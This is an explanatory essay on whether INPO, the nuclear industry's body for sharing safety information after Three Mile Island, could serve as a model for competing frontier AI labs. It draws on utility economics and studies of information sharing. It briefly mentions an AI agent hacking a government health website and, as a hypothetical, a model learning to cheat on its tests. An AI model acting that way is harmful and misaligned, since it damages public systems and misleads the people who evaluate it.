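# How far competition between AI labs undermines the nuclear industry's model of sharing safety information

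## What did nuclear utilities share after Three Mile Island, and why might AI labs not do the same?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit company in Atlanta through which American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults, near misses and accidents. The utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO has become a well-known example of industry self-regulation, and some writers suggest that frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, should copy it. Competition could make the labs less willing to share. A nuclear utility in 1979 was usually the only company with the right to sell electricity in its territory, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers, guard their methods and try to release the next model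 first.

The accident began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Water drained away for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

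Utilities reacted quickly. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript, one of INPO's founders later told the NRC, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, that by April and May of 1979 many in the industry saw that they needed a mechanism "to help each other focus on safety". A document from the period, published by the National Academies, reports that nearly every nuclear utility began an internal review and undertook to share what it learned, and that the industry's joint research institute set up a centre to work out what had happened at Three Mile Island and why. President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny. INPO's history page, *our history*, presents the founding in December as a response to that commission's recommendations. The two accounts are compatible, since the idea came months before the founding. But the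 utilities chose to cooperate while a presidential inquiry was under way, and they almost certainly expected Washington to act if they did not.

The new body's two goals were to evaluate safety standards at nuclear plants and to systematically gather and review operating experience, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025). Operating experience is the industry's term for reports of faults, near misses and accidents, along with their causes and remedies.

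### What members hand over

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. INPO lists 22 members in the chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), down from 27 in an earlier edition, the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Membership has always been small, so it is easier to notice which companies are not doing their share.

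INPO's members send it a steady flow of plant data, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive, in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The data cover the performance of individual components and systems, each plant's monthly power output, and the number of things that went wrong. About three years ago, all the stations INPO looks after, including foreign ones, began to report the same data. The managers of a plant with three reactors can now compare them with one another, and their head office can compare its plants with the whole industry.

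Utilities also take part in peer review, in which a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects a company's operations. An early INPO plan in the NRC's files described teams of four to six people, mostly INPO's own staff and possibly some employees of other utilities, visiting about once a year. INPO now employs some 300 people and borrows about 60 more from the industry. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO also examines matters that the NRC rarely does, such as how well a utility's head office performs.

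After a visit, INPO gives the plant a rating, with 1 as the highest. The electrical workers' union IBEW described how Arkansas Nuclear One rose to a 1 only two years after it had reportedly received a 3 out of 4. The public does not see these ratings, but according to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, the industry's chief executives see a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session at an annual conference. INPO's evaluations also affect what members pay for insurance, and INPO can use its authority against a member that will not improve.

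This openness between companies depends on secrecy towards everyone else. In its chapter for the NRC, INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively, and that misuse by outsiders would make the information harder to get. An INPO for AI would therefore be quite different from public transparency. A lab could publish long safety reports without telling its rivals anything useful about its failures, or it could tell its rivals about them and publish little.

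### How one plant's fault becomes everyone's lesson

Suppose a pump feeding water to a plant's steam generators fails because a technician fitted a part backwards. Under INPO's process, the plant logs the failure in its corrective action programme, the system every nuclear utility must have for analysing abnormal events, and then reports it to INPO.

INPO then sorts the reports. Place told Gallier that software now tags each incoming event with keywords that show whether it was an equipment failure or a human error, so that staff can track trends. No utility could do this alone, because one failed pump looks like bad luck until similar failures at four other companies in the same year point to a bad manual or a gap in training. INPO named its programme for this work the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. The word "significant" matters because a manager who received every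 report from every plant would soon stop reading them.

When an event or pattern matters beyond the plant where it arose, INPO writes a report that alerts other stations to the common causes and recommends what they should do. The most important reports, called Tier 1 event reports, count among the industry standards of excellence that INPO measures its members against. So a plant that has never had trouble with its pumps still has to respond to a warning about pumps, and the next visiting team can check what it did. INPO also shares event information with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, a sister body that the industry formed after the Chernobyl accident, and passes lessons it receives from foreign plants to its own members.

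The method seems to work, though it is hard to say by how much. INPO's chapter for the NRC puts the median capability factor, roughly the share of full output that a plant can deliver, above 93 percent. It also describes how INPO and its members spotted a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and took steps to reverse it. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But much of the praise comes from INPO itself, and a federal regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout, which makes INPO's own effect hard to isolate.

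In Camacho's account, Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. A plant therefore has a financial motive, apart from safety, to learn from others how to prevent one.

A plant that shares a safety lesson also helps protect itself, because utilities have a shared fate, in which one company's accident harms the whole industry through regulation, lost public trust or liability. INPO says the industry supports it because utilities know that one utility's actions affect all the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this idea and credits self-regulation with a surprising success. The harm can also cross national borders. Camacho recounts how the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany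 to close its reactors.

### The proposal to copy the model for AI

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these lessons to AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager studied voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They drew four lessons from each industry, and from these derived five recommendations for AI industry consortia and two for national regulators. One of those consortia is the Frontier Model Forum, through which most leading AI labs exchange safety and security information. They argue that the labs have the knowledge and resources to deal with new risks, and that a voluntary scheme can use both without burdening the companies too heavily. This is a good reason to want such a scheme, but it doesn't settle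 whether a lab would share its worst news with a competitor.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, uses Rees's image and calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another". Bhardwaj argues that they need to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and points to the nuclear industry as the blueprint. Part of the argument is that AI companies, like nuclear utilities, can be harmed by each other's failures. An AI agent has already hacked an Australian government health website, and a worse incident, such as the loss of a power grid or a water system, could hurt every company in the field.

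But Bhardwaj also means that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and that if one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. This has no counterpart in Rees's story, where nuclear utilities were hostages to a careless colleague's accident but had little reason to copy the carelessness. AI labs may be hostages in both ways at once. A lab that fears a common disaster has a reason to warn its rivals, but if it also fears falling behind, it has a reason to save the time and keep quiet.

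Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. Trout treats this as a collective action problem, in which each company benefits from the industry's reputation but has too little incentive to invest in protecting it. Trout also finds that fierce competition for market dominance creates short-term pressures that conflict with long-term safety, and that labs will tend to underinvest in safety research because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears a race to the bottom on safety and recommends information sharing, joint testing and pooled resources. However, the competitive pressure that makes sharing desirable also makes it unlikely.

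The wider literature on nuclear comparisons covers this less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, many of them about weapons and treaties. It lists the common objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, its development is hard to detect, non-state actors play a large part, people disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and uncertain. The list doesn't include companies' rivalry for customers, which may be the most important difference for a scheme like INPO.

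AI labs have looked outside the nuclear industry for a model. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the model as the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Brokers compete for clients, so this model may suit AI better than the nuclear one in that respect. But setting common rules is different from sharing news of faults, and a lab could follow every rule without telling its rivals what had gone wrong.

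### Three claims inside one objection

People often summarize the objection as "utilities were monopolies and AI labs are not." This combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

The first is that utilities could not lose customers to one another. Most held a franchise monopoly, a legal right to be the only seller of electricity in their territory, in return for letting a state commission set their prices. A household in Ohio that read about a badly run local reactor could not switch to a utility in Georgia. A utility therefore lost no sales by admitting fault and gained none from a neighbour's accident. AI customers can switch, some of them within a day. This makes business stealing possible, where one company gains customers because a rival suffers an accident or a loss of reputation. Business stealing works against shared fate. Labs should want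 to help prevent a scandal at a rival if it would make the public distrust all AI, but a lab has a reason to let the scandal happen if it would gain the rival's customers.

The second claim is that AI labs risk giving away more secrets than utilities did when they share safety information. Utilities bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers and all sold the same product, so they had little worth stealing. Other plants could learn from a report on the wrongly fitted pump part how to fit it properly, but they couldn't use it to take business from the plant that wrote it. An AI lab that explains how a model learned to cheat on its tests may have to describe the tests, the training method and perhaps what the model can do. The commercially useful knowledge that a rival gains from a safety disclosure is called leakage. INPO already faces a similar problem and is drawing up nondisclosure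 agreements with reactor start-ups that want to protect their designs. Governments have faced it too. Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

According to the third claim, utilities were not racing one another. A plant that spent two weeks with inspectors, or lent a good engineer to INPO for a year, lost some staff time but did not fall behind a competitor. For an AI lab, the same two weeks may decide who releases a model first, and the people best able to inspect a rival are the ones the lab can least spare. Fast development also makes safety lessons go out of date sooner. Most American reactors run for decades, so a warning about a pump stays useful for years, while a warning about one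 AI model may be out of date when its successor arrives.

If all three claims hold, INPO succeeded because its members had almost nothing to lose by being candid, and the same institution would learn little from companies that had a lot to lose. Evidence from several industries can help test these claims. Parts of the American electricity market opened to competition from the 1990s on, which tested the first claim within the nuclear industry. Airlines compete for passengers but fly much the same aircraft, so they can help separate the effect of losing customers from the effect of losing secrets. Oil and chemical companies, which do compete, have tried to copy INPO. The closest evidence on secrecy and speed together is what AI labs already tell one another and what they hold back.

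## How did regulated monopoly make openness cheap for nuclear utilities?

Early in the twentieth century, American states began to give each electric company its own territory. A utility had to invest three or four dollars in power stations, lines and other plant to earn one dollar of revenue, and if two companies equipped themselves to serve the same town, the loser's equipment would stand idle. *Nuclear Transition* (Tomain and Dowd Burton, 1987) describes the result as a bargain. In return for its monopoly, a utility had to accept the prices that a state commission set, serve everyone in its territory, and forgo moving its money to more attractive businesses. By about 1965, a single firm usually generated, transmitted and distributed the power in each territory, according to *The Deregulation of the Electricity Industry* (VanDoren, 1998).

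Commissions set prices through cost-of-service regulation, which lets a utility recover its approved costs plus a set return on its investment. The usual formula is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and fees. Depreciation spreads the cost of a plant over its working life. The rate base is the money investors have put into plant and equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return is the percentage the commission lets the utility earn on the rate base.

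Take an invented utility with a rate base of $2 billion and an allowed return of 10 percent. It joins INPO and spends $5 million a year on dues, on preparing for inspections and on lending staff. Later it also installs $50 million of new safety equipment, which it writes off over 25 years. Its yearly accounts, in millions of dollars and ignoring the extra tax, would look like this:

| | Before INPO | With INPO | With INPO and new equipment |
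|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 600 | 605 | 605 |
| Depreciation | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Taxes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Return (10% of rate base) | 200 | 200 | 205 |
| Allowed revenue | 950 | 955 | 962 |

The shareholders earn $200 million with or without INPO, because customers pay the extra $5 million. If the utility sells 19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its price rises from 5 cents to about 5.03 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays less than $3 more a year. A company selling at a fixed market price would take the $5 million out of its profit.

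The new equipment makes shareholders better off because it enlarges the rate base on which they earn a return. Economists call the resulting tendency to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect. It suggests that utilities had a financial reason to favour safety equipment and structures over cheaper measures such as better training, which counted as an operating cost and earned no return.

Now suppose a utility in the next state reads the first one's incident reports, runs its reactor better and cuts its costs by a tenth. The first utility's customers cannot switch to the second, so the first still collects its $955 million and loses nothing by having shared what it learned.

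Commissions set prices only at intervals, so a utility that took on a new cost between two reviews had to bear it until the next one. Regulated monopoly also weakened the motive to learn from others, even though it meant that utilities lost little by sharing their own lessons. If a utility used a neighbour's lesson to save $5 million, the commission would eventually pass the saving on to customers.

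### Utilities bought their reactors

Nuclear utilities mostly had no secrets worth keeping, because they ordered reactors from vendors and hired architects, engineers and contractors to design and build the rest of the plant. A monopoly could still have reason to keep secrets if, for instance, it expected to sell its technology elsewhere. The reactor vendors included Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. According to VanDoren, optimistic cost projections from the first two and the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded utilities to adopt nuclear power in the mid-1960s.

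A utility's private knowledge was mainly about how to run its plant, such as which valves stuck, which procedures confused the operators, and how long a repair took. Unlike the utilities, the vendors competed with one another for orders and owned designs. A report that a valve kept failing could embarrass its supplier, but the utility that wrote the report had no stake in the supplier's sales.

The small number of vendors also made the lessons more useful, because plants in different states could have nearly the same cooling system, as one in Ohio and one in Pennsylvania did in 1977. The lessons never transferred perfectly, since utilities hired different firms to design the rest of each plant, and even reactors of the same make ended up with different pumps, pipes and control rooms.

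### The warning from Davis-Besse

Regulated monopoly was not enough to make utilities share safety information. Before 1979 they already had franchises, recovered their costs and bought from the same few vendors, yet the lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

Toledo Edison's new Davis-Besse plant had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, as did Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 it was running at about 9 percent of full power when a fault interrupted the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. Emergency pumps started, to replace the lost water.

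The operators then judged the amount of water in the system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the cooling system. Operators at Three Mile Island would later make the same mistake. With the relief valve open, steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into this tank, so the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised the relief valve was open and closed a backup valve behind it. The reactor escaped damage, largely because at such low power it was producing little heat. Three Mile Island was at 97 percent of full power when its valve stuck, and its operators took far longer to close the backup.

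Several people understood the danger in the eighteen months between the two events. Toledo Edison reported the incident to the NRC. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate, and in November 1977 he suggested that the company tell all its customers not to stop the emergency pumps too soon. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, wrote a stronger memo warning that at full power the same sequence could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

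The memo then stalled inside the company. Staff who dealt with customers worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system and damage it in another way, and in August 1978 they asked the engineers to settle the point. When the accident at Three Mile Island began, nobody had settled it, and Babcock & Wilcox had still not sent its customers a new instruction.

Other people nearly raised the alarm. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had independently worked out that the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators during a small leak. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pursued concerns about Davis-Besse for months and took them to two NRC commissioners less than a week before the accident.

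Toledo Edison and the owners of Three Mile Island were not rivals, so fear of losing customers cannot explain why the lesson did not get from one to the other. The vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, did have competitors, so commercial secrecy could explain its silence, but the memos mostly show an unresolved engineering question and confusion about who should answer it. The NRC had no competitors and did no better. Nobody had the job of reading reports from every plant, picking out the ones that mattered and making sure that other operators acted on them.

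This is only one case, but nearly every condition favoured sharing. The reactors were the same make and had the same fault, their owners were not rivals, and engineers had written down the right answer. Monopoly may have allowed utilities to share safety information, but it did not lead them to do so.

### What changed in 1979

Rees attributes the change to what he calls communitarian regulation, in which an industry's members hold one another to common standards. The utilities adopted it because the accident had shown them how much they depended on one another.

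Utilities had formally depended on one another for years. Under a 1975 federal law, every reactor owner could owe up to $5 million per reactor towards the damage from an accident at any plant. Yet this liability hadn't led them to create a body like INPO. Before Three Mile Island, according to Tomain and Dowd Burton, people assumed that nuclear plants were safe. A company that doesn't expect an accident anywhere has little reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. The 1979 accident mainly convinced utilities that they shared a risk they had already been sharing.

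The accident also made the threat of shutdown real. Within weeks the NRC had confirmed the shutdown of the other operating Babcock & Wilcox plants until their owners made changes. These included Davis-Besse, but also plants that had never had such an incident. Three Mile Island's other reactor was undamaged but did not run again until 1985. A utility with billions of dollars invested in a reactor could now see that it might lose the use of that reactor through no fault of its own.

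Having a single national safety regulator made the companies depend on each other even more. State commissions set the utilities' prices, but the NRC licensed every utility. If each state had regulated reactor safety separately, an accident in Pennsylvania might have led to strict rules there but in few other states. Under the NRC, one careless utility could cause new rules for everyone, so the careful ones had a reason to deal with that utility before it did.

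The NRC also gave INPO's advice much of its force. INPO had pressed for improvements at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left within about a year of the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric had a secure monopoly throughout, which may have helped it ignore INPO for so long, since no customer could leave and its peers could do little more than complain.

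Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, also emphasises fear. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists questions about the industry's safety and integrity, fear of the unknown and a loss of public trust as the background to INPO's founding. The presentation's subtitle is about why self-regulation works in this industry and why others can't replicate it. A competitive industry could have the same kind of fear, though business stealing would discourage openness.

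### Did investors see a shared fate?

Investors' reaction to the Three Mile Island accident suggests that one utility's accident did harm the others. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986) write in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* that the public outcry had a dramatic impact on the shares of General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, and on equity returns throughout the electric utility industry. Share prices fell further at companies with more nuclear capacity. The extra interest that lenders demanded for risk also rose more for utilities with reactors than for those without.

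*The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* provides evidence to the contrary. It finds that utilities' betas hardly changed after the accident. A share's beta measures how strongly it moves with the stock market as a whole, and therefore how much of its risk an investor cannot remove by holding many different shares. Nuclear utilities' returns became more variable but less correlated with the market, and the two effects cancelled out. The paper concludes that a nuclear accident is an event specific to one firm, with little effect on a diversified portfolio.

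These findings can be reconciled. A share can lose much of its value in a week and have the same beta afterwards. If investors had begun to react to news about nuclear power in particular, we would expect returns to swing more widely and follow the general market less closely. An investor with a broad portfolio could disregard these swings, but the managers of a nuclear utility could not, because nearly everything they ran was exposed to the same news.

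The size of the effect is harder to establish. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* challenges the method of an earlier study by Bowen, Castanias and Daley, which added up the part of utilities' returns not explained by general market movements.

Tomain and Dowd Burton cover a longer period, comparing the market price of utilities' shares with their book value, the shareholders' investment as the accounts record it. A ratio below one means investors think the company will earn less than they could get elsewhere. In 1979–81 the average ratio was nearly the same for nuclear utilities (0.736) and the others (0.737). In 1982–84 it rose to 0.812 for nuclear utilities and 0.956 for the others, and in 1984 alone the figures were 0.735 and 1.003.

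The gap opened in 1982, three years after the accident, as the cost of unfinished reactors mounted, so the accident was probably not the main cause. The sample also makes the accident's separate effect hard to see, because it counts a utility as nuclear only if the utility was building a reactor or had recently finished or abandoned one. Bond ratings had started to slide before the accident. Standard and Poor's rated 96 percent of the utilities with reactors under construction A or better in 1970, but in 1980 it rated only 67 percent investment grade or better.

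All this supports a modest version of the shared-fate idea. Investors did treat Three Mile Island as bad news for other nuclear utilities, but over the following years those companies' own construction budgets probably hurt them more. General Public Utilities fared far worse than its peers. It stopped paying dividends in November 1979 and had not resumed them by the mid-1980s.

### The competition that utilities did face

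Although utilities were monopolies, they competed for capital, and they needed a great deal of it. Nearly two-thirds of the money they raised came from bonds and preferred stock. At one point, Philadelphia Electric had $3.4 billion of its $8.1 billion in assets tied up in its two Limerick reactors. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, found that the average return was one to two percentage points higher for nuclear utilities than for non-nuclear ones, because investors wanted more for the risk. For a company with $1 billion of shareholders' money, that is $10 million to $20 million a year.

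But competition for capital differs from competition for customers, in which one firm gains the customers another loses. When a reactor failed, lenders became warier of every utility that owned one, so the other utilities' borrowing costs were likely to rise too. Competition for capital therefore gave nuclear utilities a reason to help each other avoid accidents. It also gave each a reason to keep its own failings from the financial press, which fits INPO's secrecy towards outsiders.

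Utilities also traded power with one another. In 1965, Consolidated Edison lost a generating plant and could not buy enough electricity from its neighbours to prevent a blackout in New York. The industry then built stronger connections between utilities. A utility with spare power could therefore make money from another's breakdown, and General Public Utilities did have to buy replacement power after its accident. Still, regulators tied most wholesale prices to costs and passed much of the gain on to customers, so these sales gave utilities little reason to want a neighbour's plant to fail.

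Customers were not completely captive either. Large industrial users could relocate or generate their own power, and a 1978 federal law required utilities to buy electricity from independent producers. By 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), independent producers had 32,700 megawatts of capacity, and 27 states had adopted or were developing competitive bidding for new supply. But most of this competition came after utilities founded INPO, as did the wider opening of electricity markets in the 1990s.

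State commissions could also compare one utility with another. In principle this might have discouraged sharing, since a utility that helped others improve would look worse beside them, but sharing could do little to change how a utility with an expensive reactor compared. In 1988 the cheapest privately owned nuclear plants in the National Research Council's figures produced electricity for 1.6 cents a kilowatt-hour and the most expensive for 11.3 cents. Almost all of that difference came from the cost of building and financing the plants. Operation and maintenance, the part that shared experience could most directly improve, averaged only 1.5 cents.

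The most serious risk was that a commission could refuse to let a utility recover costs it did not consider reasonable and prudent. American utilities cancelled orders for 117 nuclear plants between 1972 and 1990. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* describes how the commissions' accounting rules divided the billions already spent among shareholders, customers and taxpayers. Commissions also refused costs for some finished plants. New York's commission did not let Long Island Lighting charge customers for about $1.4 billion of what it had spent on its Shoreham reactor.

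Tomain and Dowd Burton argue that regulators were generally too lenient with utilities, and that sharing losses with customers encouraged more bad investment. Even so, utilities were never guaranteed to recover their costs. Tomain and Dowd Burton also note that, in theory, a utility had little reason to spend more on safety than its peers if the extra cost would come out of its profits.

The invented utility with the $2 billion rate base paid INPO $5 million a year and passed the cost on to its customers. If the commission decided that the utility had wasted $200 million building its reactor and removed that sum from the rate base, shareholders would lose $20 million a year in returns and might never get the $200 million back. If the commission blamed a shutdown on bad management, it could also refuse to let the utility charge customers for replacement power. An engineer's honest account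 of how the staff had caused that shutdown would be useful evidence for the commission's lawyers. Candour could therefore cost a monopoly a lot of money, but the danger came from regulators and litigants, and the utility in the next state was one of the safer places to send the report.

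## When does it pay a company to tell its rivals about a danger?

A company that competes with the recipient of its bad news has more to weigh than a nuclear utility had. Suppose a company finds a fault in its own product that a rival's product may share. A simple inequality can illustrate the choice. Warning the rival pays if

Δp × (S − B) + R > L

where

- Δp is the amount by which the warning cuts the rival's yearly risk of an accident
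- S is what the rival's accident would cost the company that gives the warning, because of their shared fate
- B is the business that this company would take from the rival after the accident
- R is the value of the lessons it receives in return
- L is the cost of leakage and of legal exposure, such as a lawsuit that uses the warning as evidence.

In an invented example, the warning cuts the rival's risk of an accident by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01). An accident at the rival would cost the company $5 billion through stricter rules and lost public trust, but would also bring it $2 billion of the rival's business. The company would lose $3 billion overall, so cutting the risk by one point is worth $30 million. If leakage and legal exposure cost $50 million, the company is $20 million worse off for warning its rival.

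| In $ million | Δp × (S − B) | R | L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor, nothing in return | 30 | 0 | 50 | −20 |
| Competitor, useful lessons in return | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Competitor, little leakage | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Regional monopoly | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The monopoly does $70 million better than the competitor that gets nothing in return. Business stealing accounts for only $20 million of this difference and leakage for the other $50 million, even though B is 40 times as large as L. This is because the company gains B only if the accident happens, but pays L every time it gives a warning. When accidents are rare, the risk of losing secrets can therefore matter more to a company than the chance of winning customers. A monopoly that faced the same $50 million cost, perhaps because a state commission might get hold of its report, would only break even.

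If B were larger than S, the company would profit from the rival's accident. A warning would then leave the company worse off unless it got something in return, even if the warning leaked nothing. Its managers might still warn the rival because people could be hurt, a motive that is not included in the inequality.

Whether a warning pays also depends on the number of companies. A member of INPO warns many plants at once, and four warnings like the one in the example would be worth $120 million. Leakage would also rise, though perhaps not fourfold. A company can expect a larger share of the business that a disgraced rival loses when it has fewer competitors, so each of the few frontier AI labs could hope for a large share.

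The inequality also leaves out the accident's cost to the rival. If that were $20 billion, the warning would be worth $200 million to the rival, so the rival could easily cover the sender's $20 million shortfall. But the rival cannot judge what a warning is worth until it has heard the warning, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Companies usually need a standing arrangement to get round this, such as membership of a body in which everyone reports.

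### Free riding without competition

Companies may fail to share even when they are not rivals and sharing leaks nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) studies the centres that the US government had encouraged industries to set up, where companies exchange reports of computer break-ins and ways to prevent them. In the paper's model, two companies each decide how much to spend on security and how much of their security knowledge to share. Gordon and colleagues left out business stealing so that they could look for subtler obstacles. One company's break-in does not harm the other, and sharing leaks nothing of commercial value, so S, B and L are all zero.

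Suppose each company, on its own, would spend $10 million on security. In the simplest version of the model, if both share half of what they know, every dollar one spends is worth 50 cents to the other. Each can then cut its spending to about $6.7 million and be as safe as before.

If the first company stops sharing while the second continues, the second gets no more help and goes back to spending $10 million. Half of that still benefits the first company, which needs to spend only $5 million. The second company has the same incentive to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues prove that if each company chooses for itself, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to share nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, neither company can gain by changing only its own choice.

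In the model, a company that shares gives its partner a reason to spend less, and so has less to learn from the partner later. This free riding doesn't depend on competition, so it could also occur among regional monopolies, and it may be part of the reason utilities had no INPO before 1979. INPO's inspections help to limit it.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each company for the other's actual losses and paying each a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A company that held back a useful lesson would then help pay for the break-in that followed. Shared fate has a similar effect on utilities without any fee. The computer security centres had neither a fee nor a shared fate. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said they told such a centre about security incidents, and about 48 percent said they told nobody.

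### Steel mills that traded know-how

Some direct competitors help one another. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the eleven traded technical know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained another company's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The managers knew they were trading something valuable, and one at Bayou Steel said the exchange "must be reciprocal".

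Von Hippel explains the trading by comparing the value a company gets from know-how it shares with a rival to the extra value of being the only one of the two to have it. Suppose two mills each know a different trick, which is worth $10 million a year to any mill that uses it and another $4 million to a mill that keeps it from the other.

- If neither mill shares, each earns $14 million from its own trick.
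- If both share, each earns $20 million from the two tricks.
- If only one shares, it earns $10 million and the other earns $24 million.

A mill earns the most in any one year by taking the other's trick and giving nothing back. But the other mill would then stop helping, so both earn more over many years by continuing to trade. If secrecy were worth an extra $15 million instead of $4 million, each mill would earn $25 million by keeping quiet and only $20 million by trading, and the trade would end. Von Hippel's condition for trading, that R must be larger than L, is the inequality without its accident term.

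Most of the know-how that engineers exchanged was useful but not vital. A competent engineer at the other mill could have worked it out with enough time and money, so the mill that shared it gave up little. One mill had a more valuable secret, which earned it an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other minimill could roll a certain shape of steel. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, and its sales department was furious.

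The eleventh company, Quanex, did not trade. It said it had nothing to learn from the other mills and that secrecy was normal among its real competitors, the makers of specialty steel. An AI lab that thinks it is far ahead could reason the same way, since it would expect R to be small.

Engineers at aerospace companies told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely with rivals, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near and resumed after the contract was awarded. A company with months to spare can rediscover what a rival won't tell it, but it can't do so just before a deadline, so secrecy is temporarily more valuable. AI labs release models so often that they may nearly always be in the position of an aerospace company about to bid.

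Von Hippel relied mostly on telephone interviews and could not check what the mills said about trading know-how, though managers at different companies gave detailed and similar accounts. Most of the know-how concerned the cost and quality of steel. He mentions safety only briefly, citing chemical companies that share what they know about the hazards of dioxin. Admitting an accident is harder than sharing production know-how because it can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But sharing a safety lesson, unlike sharing a better way to make steel, may also protect the company that does it.

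### Could competition encourage sharing?

In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) found that companies may share more when they compete more closely. Their model covers the same kind of computer security centre that Gordon and colleagues studied, but its two companies sell competing products. The companies first choose how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other, then set their prices.

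A company that shares more runs a greater risk that customers will hear about its break-ins, and some of those who do will leave. Its rival becomes more attractive, partly because customers trust a product more when its maker can learn from others. As demand for its product grows, the rival raises its price. The first company can then raise its own price, because its customers would have to pay more if they switched. This benefit is greatest when the products are close substitutes, since a company's sales then depend heavily on its rival's price.

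A stripped-down version of the model makes the effect easier to see. Hold security spending fixed, and let s be the fraction of its information that a company shares. Let the customers it loses through leaks be k × s². Each company then shares

s = m × v / 4k

where m measures how closely the products compete, from 0 for local monopolies to nearly 1 for close substitutes, and v is the extra demand the rival would gain if the company shared everything. If v is twice k, companies share 20 percent of their information when m is 0.4 and 40 percent when m is 0.8. Local monopolies share nothing.

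Nuclear utilities were local monopolies and shared a great deal of safety information. The model does not account for this because it assumes that a break-in at one company never harms its rivals, so a company's only reason to help a rival is to make it charge more. The inequality has no term for this effect on prices, which could make sharing profitable for some competitors even when the sum of the other terms is slightly negative.

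Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on customers becoming more confident when companies share information. If sharing made customers more worried about both companies, neither would share anything. The result also weakens when shared information cuts the rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then lower its prices and take customers. A safety lesson that also made an AI model cheaper to run could have this effect. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that companies compete on price and don't race to release a product first, so the finding may not apply to AI labs.

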